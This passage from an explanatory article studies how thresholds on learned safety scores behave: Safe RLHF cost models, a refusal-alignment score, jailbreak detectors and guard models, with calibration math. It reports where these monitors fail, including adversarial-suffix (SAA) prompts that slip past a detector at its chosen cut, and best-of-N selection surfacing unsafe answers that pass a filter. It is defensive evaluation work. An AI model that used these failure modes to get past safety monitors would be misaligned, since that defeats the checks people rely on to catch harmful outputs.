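| 47 | 7.7% | 19% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 43.3 | 12.9% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 40.2 | 18.7% | 1% | 13% | 2% |

The team could also use the last column to choose the cut. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag any answer with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful, which again gives a cut of about 43.3. Both methods require knowing how scores relate to true harm, and a good ranking doesn't provide that.

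### Comparisons leave the zero undefined

For some scores, even the grader's developers don't know which value marks the boundary. Many cost models learn from comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability that they choose answer a over answer b as

σ(C(a) − C(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

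and C is the cost score. If a is the answer that people chose, training minimizes the average of −log σ(C(a) − C(b)).

Costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do 103 and 101, or −5 and −7. Adding the same constant to both costs doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. A gap of 2 predicts that people will choose the answer with the higher cost 88% of the time, but no value of the cost means that an answer is acceptable.

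When both answers in every pair respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Only the network's tendency to produce similar outputs for similar prompts links the scores of answers about poison to those of answers about gossip.

### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero

Dai and colleagues solved this in Safe RLHF by collecting labels as well as comparisons. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and separately judged which of two answers was more harmful. If a is the more harmful answer, the loss for the pair is

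−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a × C(a)) − log σ(s_b × C(b))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The two added terms penalize negative costs for harmful answers and positive costs for harmless ones. In effect, each label is a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. A constant added to every cost no longer cancels.

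Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on all their rounds of data. On test data, it put 86% of answers on the correct side of zero but ordered only 70% of pairs correctly. Ordering was probably the harder task, because the crowdworkers agreed on only 67% of safety comparisons.

The training constraint applies to the average cost, so some answers can be unsafe even when zero is the correct threshold. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero.

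### What critics say about the loss

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons between answers can outweigh the answers' safety labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and people always judge a second answer, also labelled safe, to be more harmful. Five answers form ten pairs but have only five labels, so the example gives the comparisons twice the weight of the labels. The best-fitting cost for the second answer is then about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

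The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't have this imbalance. It includes the labels of both answers in every pair, so an answer that appears in more comparisons also has more label terms. With equal weights, the best cost for the second answer satisfies σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45, below zero.

Another example in the paper puts the safe answer where Safe RLHF puts the more harmful one, so it penalizes a correct ordering. With the positions corrected, the comparison adds only 0.03 to that pair's loss.

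The cost model may still misplace the boundary for other reasons. It passed only 94 of 1,000 answers as safe, while people judged at least 714 of them safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to words such as "dangerous", which also appear in refusals. The counts alone don't show whether a higher threshold would have fixed this or whether the model also ranked the answers incorrectly.

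Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that such labels do not capture degrees of harm. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found it much less effective at making a language model harmless. Comparisons can show how answers on the same side of the safety boundary differ, in addition to the information labels give about where that boundary lies.

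### Later methods that drop the labels

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train their cost model on comparisons alone, yet still treat costs above 0 as harmful. They add a safety test before releasing a language model. The test measures the costs of the model's answers to m held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence limit for the average:

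mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t distribution. The model passes only if this limit is no higher than the allowed cost. If the statistical assumptions hold and the prompts in use resemble those in the test, the probability of releasing a model whose average cost is too high is at most a chosen value, such as 10%.

This guarantee concerns the learned cost, not true harm. Subtracting 10 from every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, but a language model with an average cost of 5 would then average −5 and could pass. Chittepu and colleagues also tried limits as low as −12. Without labels, nobody can tell which of these limits corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm.

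*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* has the same gap. Its cost model also learns from comparisons alone, and the method picks the answer with the highest reward minus λ times cost. If λ is fixed, adding a constant to every cost shifts every total equally, so the same answer wins. But the method chooses λ to keep the average cost within a set budget, so the constant changes λ and can change which answer wins. The paper's finite-sample guarantee limits the error in λ but doesn't limit how harmful the answers are.

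A small set of labels, like the 200 that Haroon and Fleming used to set their threshold, can fill this gap.

### Same ranking, different scores

A score can have an arbitrary scale even if it runs neatly from 0 to 100. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a refusal-alignment score for checking whether modified versions of an open-weight model still refuse harmful requests. They compare each version's internal activity with a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the official model. The weaker the match, the larger the drop d. After adjusting d with data on how some models behave, they convert it into a score:

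RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5 × (d − 0.75)))

The 5 sets the curve's steepness and the 0.75 sets its centre. Across 18 models left out of the calibration, the score had a rank correlation of 0.851 with the share of harmful requests that each model did not help with.

Huang and colleagues then varied the centre from 0.40 to 1.10 and the steepness from 2 to 10. The rank correlation stayed at 0.851 throughout, because the curve always falls as d rises. But changing the centre moved the scores by up to 19.67 points on average, and changing the steepness moved them by up to 15.44 points. A model with a drop of 0.75 scores 50 with the original centre, 15 with a centre of 0.40 and 85 with a centre of 1.10. If a company required a score of at least 60, that model would pass only with the centre of 1.10.

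The top of the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety either. An official model has a drop of zero by definition, so it always scores 97.70. Yet the official Llama model helped with 10.6% of harmful requests, Gemma with 23.0% and Qwen with 23.6%. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of safe behaviour.

### Recalibration with a line or a staircase

With labelled cases, a team can convert scores to the outcome's scale. The simplest conversion is the regression line from the running example, which replaces each score P with 1.5P − 3.5. The team can then set its cut at 70, but this equals a cut of 49 on the original scores and misses 31% of harmful answers. Answers with a predicted harm of 70 have an average true harm of 70, so about half of them are harmful. Cautious users would therefore need a lower cut even after recalibration.

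Using the line also assumes the relation is linear across the whole range. Mild answers usually make up most of the labelled sample, so they largely determine the line that the team then uses for severe answers.

Isotonic regression assumes only that average harm never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled cases by score, and wherever the outcome falls from one case to the next, it replaces the values with their average. It repeats this until the values form a step function that never decreases.

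The next table shows isotonic regression applied to eight Llama models from the study by Huang and colleagues. In these models, lower alignment with the refusal direction should mean more harmful behaviour.

| Model | Alignment | Harmful requests it helped with | Isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | 0.238 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Configurable | 0.106 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.061 | 28.1% | 28.1% |
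| Fireplace 2 | 0.049 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Lexi Uncensored V2 | 0.004 | 93.9% | 78.6% |
| Uncensored | −0.103 | 63.3% | 78.6% |
| DarkIdol Uncensored | −0.140 | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Abliterated | −0.168 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

Lexi Uncensored V2 has higher alignment than Uncensored but helped with far more harmful requests. No consistently falling curve can put these two models in the right order, so isotonic regression gives both the same estimate, about 15 points off for each. The estimates for the other models look excellent partly because the method is flexible. With one model on each step, it fits chance variation along with any real pattern.

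Neither method can restore lost resolution, as with the Mistral version that gave 93% of proposals the same score.

However, correcting groups separately can change the order, as adding 24 points to the Welsh answers in the earlier example would. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that sorts inputs into clusters. They fitted a separate straight-line correction to each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the harmless data from unfamiliar sources. Across six language models, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.986. Using the same upward-sloping line for all clusters would have left every AUROC unchanged.

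### Choosing a cut from labelled cases

A team can also use labelled cases to set the threshold directly, without changing the scores. It needs n harmful answers that were not used to train or adjust the grader. The team sorts these answers by score, sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, and flags any answer that scores at or above it.

If the cut is set at the kth lowest score among n harmful answers and there are no ties, a new harmful answer from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions around the existing scores. It falls below the cut in k of them, so the probability of a miss is k / (n + 1). With 99 harmful answers and the cut at the fifth lowest score, this is 5%.

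That 5% is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, and an unlucky sample could produce a cut that misses more. For a stronger guarantee, the team can place the cut at the lowest of the n scores. The true miss rate then exceeds 5% only if none of the n answers came from the lowest-scoring 5% of harmful answers, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 59 answers, that probability is just under 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% with the same confidence takes 299 harmful answers.

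In the running example, finding 59 harmful answers would require labelling about 880 random answers, and finding 299 would require about 4,500. The lowest of 59 harmful scores would typically be around 41. Setting the threshold there flags 17% of all answers, compared with 13% for the threshold that misses exactly 5% of harmful answers, so using the small sample leads to more false alarms.

This method assumes that the labels are correct, that the labelled answers are independent, and that future harmful answers will resemble the labelled ones. It does not assume a bell-shaped distribution or a straight-line relationship.

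Teams can easily break these assumptions by labelling only the answers that an existing filter flags. No harmful answer in such a sample can score below the filter's current threshold, so almost any threshold already in use would pass under this method.

The guarantee also counts every miss equally, so the missed 5% could include the most dangerous answers. A poor grader can meet the guarantee too, but only by flagging a large share of answers. The noisier harm grader, whose correlation with harm is 0.60, would have to flag about 58% of all answers to miss only 5% of the harmful ones.

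### Few false alarms can go with many misses

Harmless answers are much easier to collect than harmful ones, so a team may set its cut to limit false alarms. Suppose it chooses a cut for each grader that flags 5% of harmless answers. The original harm grader's cut is about 44.7 and misses 9% of harmful answers, while the noisier grader's is about 58.5 and misses 65%. The team cannot tell from the scores of harmless answers alone how many harmful answers fall below the cut.

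Chen and colleagues recognize this limit in their theory. Their detector learns only from safe data and flags inputs that look unusual. They prove a bound on how often its decisions about safe inputs differ from those of an ideal version of the same detector. The share of unsafe inputs it catches also depends on how those inputs are distributed, which safe data cannot determine.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over every possible threshold, so it can be high even if performance is poor at the one threshold a team uses. In tests on Llama 3 8B, one detector had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 45.7% of unsafe cases at a 5% false alarm rate. If the safe and unsafe scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would have meant catching about 70%. Another detector in the same study had an AUROC of 0.83 on a Mistral model and 0.84 on Llama 3 8B, but it caught 69% of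 unsafe cases on the Mistral model and 19% on Llama.

### A small calibration error can hide a large one at the cut

When a proxy gives the probability that an answer is harmful, researchers often summarize its calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with the share of answers that are actually harmful. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

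ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average prediction − observed share|

Because of this weighting, a bin with few answers barely affects the result. Here is an invented sample of 10,000 answers:

| Answers | Average prediction | Actually harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 points | 0 |
| 700 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 |
| 200 | 40% | 85% | 45 points | 0.9 points |
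| 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |

The ECE is only 0.9 percentage points, but if the team blocks answers with a predicted probability of 50% or more, it lets through all 200 answers in the badly calibrated bin, 170 of which are harmful. Overall, it misses 249 of the 339 harmful answers, or 73%. If the predictions in that bin had been correct, the team would have blocked those answers and missed only 23%.

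The choice of bins can also hide errors. If half the predictions in a bin are 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the bin's gap is zero. A proxy can even have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between any two answers. In the running example, a grader that gave every answer a 6.7% probability of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated on average, but any cut would flag either all the answers or none.

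When a decision depends on a threshold, the gap between predicted and observed harm rates near that threshold is more informative than the expected calibration error (ECE). Few answers may fall near the threshold, so the estimated gap needs its own confidence interval. If only 20 labelled answers fall there and half are harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share runs from roughly 30% to 70%.

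## Tests of thresholds on safety detectors and learned cost scores

In 2026, several teams measured both how well learned safety scores rank cases and how well a threshold on those scores works. With both results, a reader can tell a poor score from a good score with a misplaced threshold.

### One score, three ways to set the threshold

Haroon and Fleming ran the cleanest of these tests, using offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. Each of their 15 simulated robot tasks has a safety cost, and an episode's total cost should stay within a limit of 20 or 25. They scored every recorded episode, kept those above a threshold, and trained a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) to imitate them.

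A higher score is supposed to mean a safer episode, so a good score has a strongly negative correlation with cost.

| Tasks | Rank correlation of score and true cost | Policies within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Moving under a speed limit | −0.72 to −0.90 | 4 of 5 |
| Reaching a goal | −0.65 to −0.75 | 4 of 4 |
| Pressing buttons | −0.55 to −0.64 | 3 of 4 |
| Moving in a circle | −0.70 and −0.93 | 1 of 2 |

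The correlation did not reliably predict which policies would be safe. The button tasks had the weakest correlations, yet three of the four policies stayed within budget. On Swimmer, a speed-limit task, the correlation was −0.90, but the policy's average cost was 59, over the budget of 20.

The policies in the table come from thresholds set with labels. For each task, Haroon and Fleming drew 200 episodes at random and labelled each only by whether it exceeded the budget. They then tested a series of thresholds, from one that keeps the top 15% of episodes towards one that keeps 70%, and stopped at the first that failed. A threshold passes if the labels are good evidence that at most 25% of the episodes above it exceed the budget. For example, if 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%, at most four of those 30 may exceed the budget. If the strictest threshold fails, the method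 issues no certificate and keeps a cautious share of episodes, based on a low estimate of how many are safe.

The method issued a certificate on only four tasks, but its policies, including those trained without a certificate, stayed within budget on 12 of the 15. Haroon and Fleming then kept the same score but set the threshold from comparisons alone. They took the episodes that had supplied the less safe clip in a set of held-out comparisons and put the threshold above 90% of those episodes' scores. With this threshold, policies stayed within budget on only 4 tasks. Since the score was the same, the drop from 12 to 4 is due to the threshold.

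Another threshold set without labels did better. Keeping the top quarter of episodes on every task gave safe policies on 10 of the 15. This rule fails when safe episodes are rare. On Hopper, only 11% of the episodes were safe, so at least 56% of the top quarter had to be unsafe, even with a perfect ranking. The policy's cost was 60, compared with 20 when the share of episodes kept matched the share that were safe.

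The ranking still mattered, because policies trained on randomly chosen episodes were safe on only one task. But a classifier trained on 200 labels, with no comparisons, led to safe policies on 11 tasks, almost as good a result as the full method's.

The certificate covers the episodes used for training, not the policy trained on them. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the resulting policy was still unsafe. The guarantee also limits the share of all runs of the procedure that issue a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the labelling on the PointGoal2 task with thousands of random samples, about 5% of the samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The procedure still met its guarantee, because that 5% is below the promised limit of 10%.

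### False-alarm limits on real users' prompts

In the robot experiments, the simulator's cost function provided all the labels, and the labeled cases came from the same collection as the rest. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the cases come from a different source. They studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity, and added a simpler detector that looks for unusual text. For each detector, they set a threshold that flags 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied each threshold to harmless prompts from real users.

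The MTK detector's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat, a collection of real-user prompts, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, another real-user collection, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model. Setting a threshold with only 200 prompts could raise a rate to about 9% by chance, but most of the rates were higher. The small sample is not the main cause, because MTK produced fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold with equally few ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also carried over better between the two real-user collections than from Dolly to either of them.

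The next table shows the results for four detectors on the Llama-2 model. The last two columns use thresholds set on ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% limit on real prompts | Attacks caught, 1% limit on real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.94 | 24% | 97% | 57% | 13% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 20% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
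| GradSafe | 0.94 | 8% | 78% | 70% | 22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.89 | 8% | 62% | 49% | 8% |

MTK has a detection rate of 97% at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but on real prompts the same threshold flags almost one harmless prompt in four. Holding false alarms near 5% reduces its detection rate to 57%. GradSafe has almost the same AUROC and detects 70%.

These averages cover 12 kinds of attack, some of which a detector may miss almost completely. One kind, called SAA, adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK separated SAA prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.94, but caught only 11% of the SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%.

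This can happen when the attacks have nearly identical scores. If every attack gets the same score, and that score is higher than those of 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is then just above the attacks' score and catches none of them, while one that flags 7% catches them all. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at its 5% threshold.

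MTK scores each prompt by comparing it with a set of harmless and harmful examples, so Tehabsim and colleagues tried replacing 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%. A threshold is therefore valid only for the exact set of examples in use when it was set.

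### Default thresholds and probabilities on unfamiliar data

Many classifiers output a probability and flag anything above 0.5. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When the classifiers were trained on 17 datasets and tested on the one left out, the AUROC across all held-out prompts fell to 0.912.

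On the held-out prompts, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.793 at the default threshold, which flags prompts with a stated probability of at least 0.5. The best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848. The best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

Part of this variation comes from the F1 score rather than the classifier. In BIPIA, one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the prompts are malicious. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98 there, so a very low threshold would suit almost any mediocre classifier. The other dataset, deepset, is only 37% malicious, so its low threshold needs a different explanation. Even when the best threshold is far from 0.5, using 0.5 may make little difference. For the dataset whose best threshold was 0.73, it lowered F1 by less than one percentage point. Fomin also chose the best thresholds using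 the test labels, which a team facing a new kind of prompt would not have.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used the same leave-one-out design in a study for companies that aren't allowed to read their users' messages. They trained models to estimate the probability that a safety filter's decision is correct, and tested them on 13 datasets with three filters. The model with the lowest calibration error, 0.21 (21 percentage points), also had the highest AUROC. The AUROCs, which Faulkner and colleagues describe as high, ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, well below those of the jailbreak detectors.

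Even this modest ranking helped identify which decisions to trust. Accepting every decision gave error rates of 33% to 44%, depending on the filter. Accepting only the highest-scoring 38% to 52% of decisions lowered the error rate to 15% for each filter. But Faulkner and colleagues chose these cut-offs using the test results. With probabilities this far off, a company that accepted decisions with a stated probability of at least 85% could not expect an error rate of 15% or less.

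In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, which classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on any one threshold. The table gives averages over several datasets for five of the models. They developed LLaDA-Guard themselves.

| Guard model | Ranking (1 is perfect) | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Calibration error |
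|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Qwen3Guard had the best ranking score but a higher calibration error than Llama Guard 3, which ranked less well. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard ranked better than LLaDA-Guard (0.90 against 0.85) but had a lower F1 (0.69 against 0.78). The gap was most extreme for ShieldGemma 2B, which had a ranking score of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.26 on a set of paired safe and unsafe answers. If half of those answers are unsafe, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. ShieldGemma's scores helped distinguish safe from unsafe answers, but most of the unsafe answers must have scored below 0.5. Lek and colleagues did not adjust any model's threshold, so a team with labelled cases could probably narrow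 these gaps by doing so.

### Thresholds that stayed within their limit

Medical summaries provide a contrary result. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had a language model score how well a patient's record supports each sentence of an AI-written summary, and flagged the sentences with low scores for a doctor to check. They wanted at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that nobody had flagged. If R is the share of n labelled summaries in which this happens, a threshold is acceptable when

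n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 labelled summaries, at most 51 are allowed to contain an unsupported sentence that is not flagged. Bedi and colleagues chose the threshold that met this limit with the fewest flags, then tested it on other summaries from the same dataset. Over 100 random splits of each of five datasets, the average failure rate was between 6% and 13%, and the method flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences.

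A similar method searched for important facts left out of the summaries. On average it missed 2% to 10% of the omissions per document, again within a limit of 15%. But on the three datasets with the longest documents, it highlighted 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so the doctor would still have to read most of the original text.

The method uses two thresholds to find omissions, because it highlights a source sentence only if the sentence seems both important and missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues warn against calibrating one threshold and then adding another by judgement, because the second can hide omissions that the first would have caught. They therefore tested pairs of thresholds together.

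GPT-5 supplied the labels in these tests. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the method flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported, which suggests the thresholds are also useful when judged against human labels.

These thresholds held partly because random splits draw the calibration and test documents from the same source, as the guarantee requires. The method's success is therefore consistent with the failures on unfamiliar prompts. Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating with local examples in each new setting. Holding out a whole dataset is a harder test, but public datasets may differ from one another more or less than they differ from a company's own traffic. Prompts from real users come closest to deployment, though WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically.

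None of the prompt studies tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The studies counted how many malicious prompts the detectors caught but did not measure how much harm this prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automatic classifier had labeled harmful and found that only three contained harmful information someone could act on. The robot experiments did measure the consequences of a threshold, but only in a simulator.

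### Selection changes the errors that matter

In all the prompt and summary tests, the cases existed before anyone scored them. A developer can also use a proxy to choose a system's output, for example by having a language model write several answers and returning the one with the lowest harm score. The returned answers are then not a random sample of the answers on which the team validated the proxy.

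Suppose the model writes four answers to each prompt and the team returns the one scored lowest by the noisier harm grader, whose correlation with true harm is 0.60. Harm varies among the four answers as it does across all answers. The average score falls from 29 to 8.4, but average true harm falls only from 40 to 27.6. The grader's random errors average zero over all answers but −13 among the returned ones, because an answer is more likely to be returned if the grader scored it too low by chance. The average gap between score and harm grows from 11 points to 19, and the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.47.

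The regression line fitted beforehand, 22.6 + 0.6P, remains accurate after this kind of selection and predicts an average harm of 27.6. It can become inaccurate when something besides the score affects the selection. Wachi and colleagues analyse a common case, in which a system draws N answers, discards those that fail a safety filter, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward (a learned estimate of quality). They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is actually unsafe.

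In the simplest example, a small share of answers is unsafe but passes the filter, the rest are safe, and the reward model prefers the unsafe ones. The system therefore returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of the N answers is unsafe. If the unsafe share is 1%, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 1% for one answer, 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If reward were unrelated to safety, the probability would stay at 1% for any N. An audit of randomly chosen answers would find 1% unsafe in both cases.

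The reward model doesn't have to prefer every unsafe answer. Pick any reward level, and let A be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and exceeds that level. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The system is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one unsafe answer exceeds the level and no safe one does, so the probability of safety hacking is at least

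(1 − A)ᴺ − (1 − A − B)ᴺ

With A = 0.1%, B = 1% and N = 300, this is 70%. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as N grows if unsafe answers increasingly dominate at the highest rewards, even if the average errors of the filter and the reward model are tiny. In their experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe answer outranked every safe one also rose with N.

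A high correlation between score and harm gives only limited protection against selection. As with the stand-in reference, rescale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split harm into a part that follows the score and a remainder, V:

T = rP + √(1 − r²) × V

V averages zero over ordinary answers, but the validation study doesn't determine its average over the answers a system selects. If the system keeps a fraction q of the answers and this moves the average score by a, the average of V can move by up to √(1/q − 1 − a²).

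Suppose the system keeps the 10% of answers with the lowest harm scores, the scores are normally distributed, and harm has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the correlation between scores and harm is 0.95, average harm must fall by at least 18 points, but if it is 0.60, average harm could rise by 18 points. If the system keeps only the lowest-scoring 1%, average harm could rise by 9 points even with a correlation of 0.95. These are worst cases, in which the errors are concentrated among the lowest scores, as with the grader that underrates every harmful answer in a rare language.

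Haroon and Fleming found that filtering episodes by reward pushed the policy over its cost budget on Hopper, where their method had not issued a certificate. The policy trained on all the selected episodes had an average cost of 3, against a budget of 20. When they kept only the half of those episodes with the highest reward, the average cost rose to 82. On the four tasks with certificates, the policies stayed within budget after the same step.

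Limiting how strongly the system selects reduces the damage. Wachi and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, which is 1 if the system picks at random among the answers that pass the filter and grows as it concentrates on fewer of them. If a share κ of the passing answers is unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, this is 11% no matter how many answers the system draws. Limiting selection doesn't remove the unsafe answers that the filter lets through, and Wachi and colleagues note that it isn't always safer than taking the answer with the highest reward.

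A team can check for this problem by labelling the answers the whole system returns after selection. In the example with 100 answers per prompt, five returned answers would include at least one unsafe answer more than 99% of the time. Five randomly chosen answers that passed the filter would include one 5% of the time.
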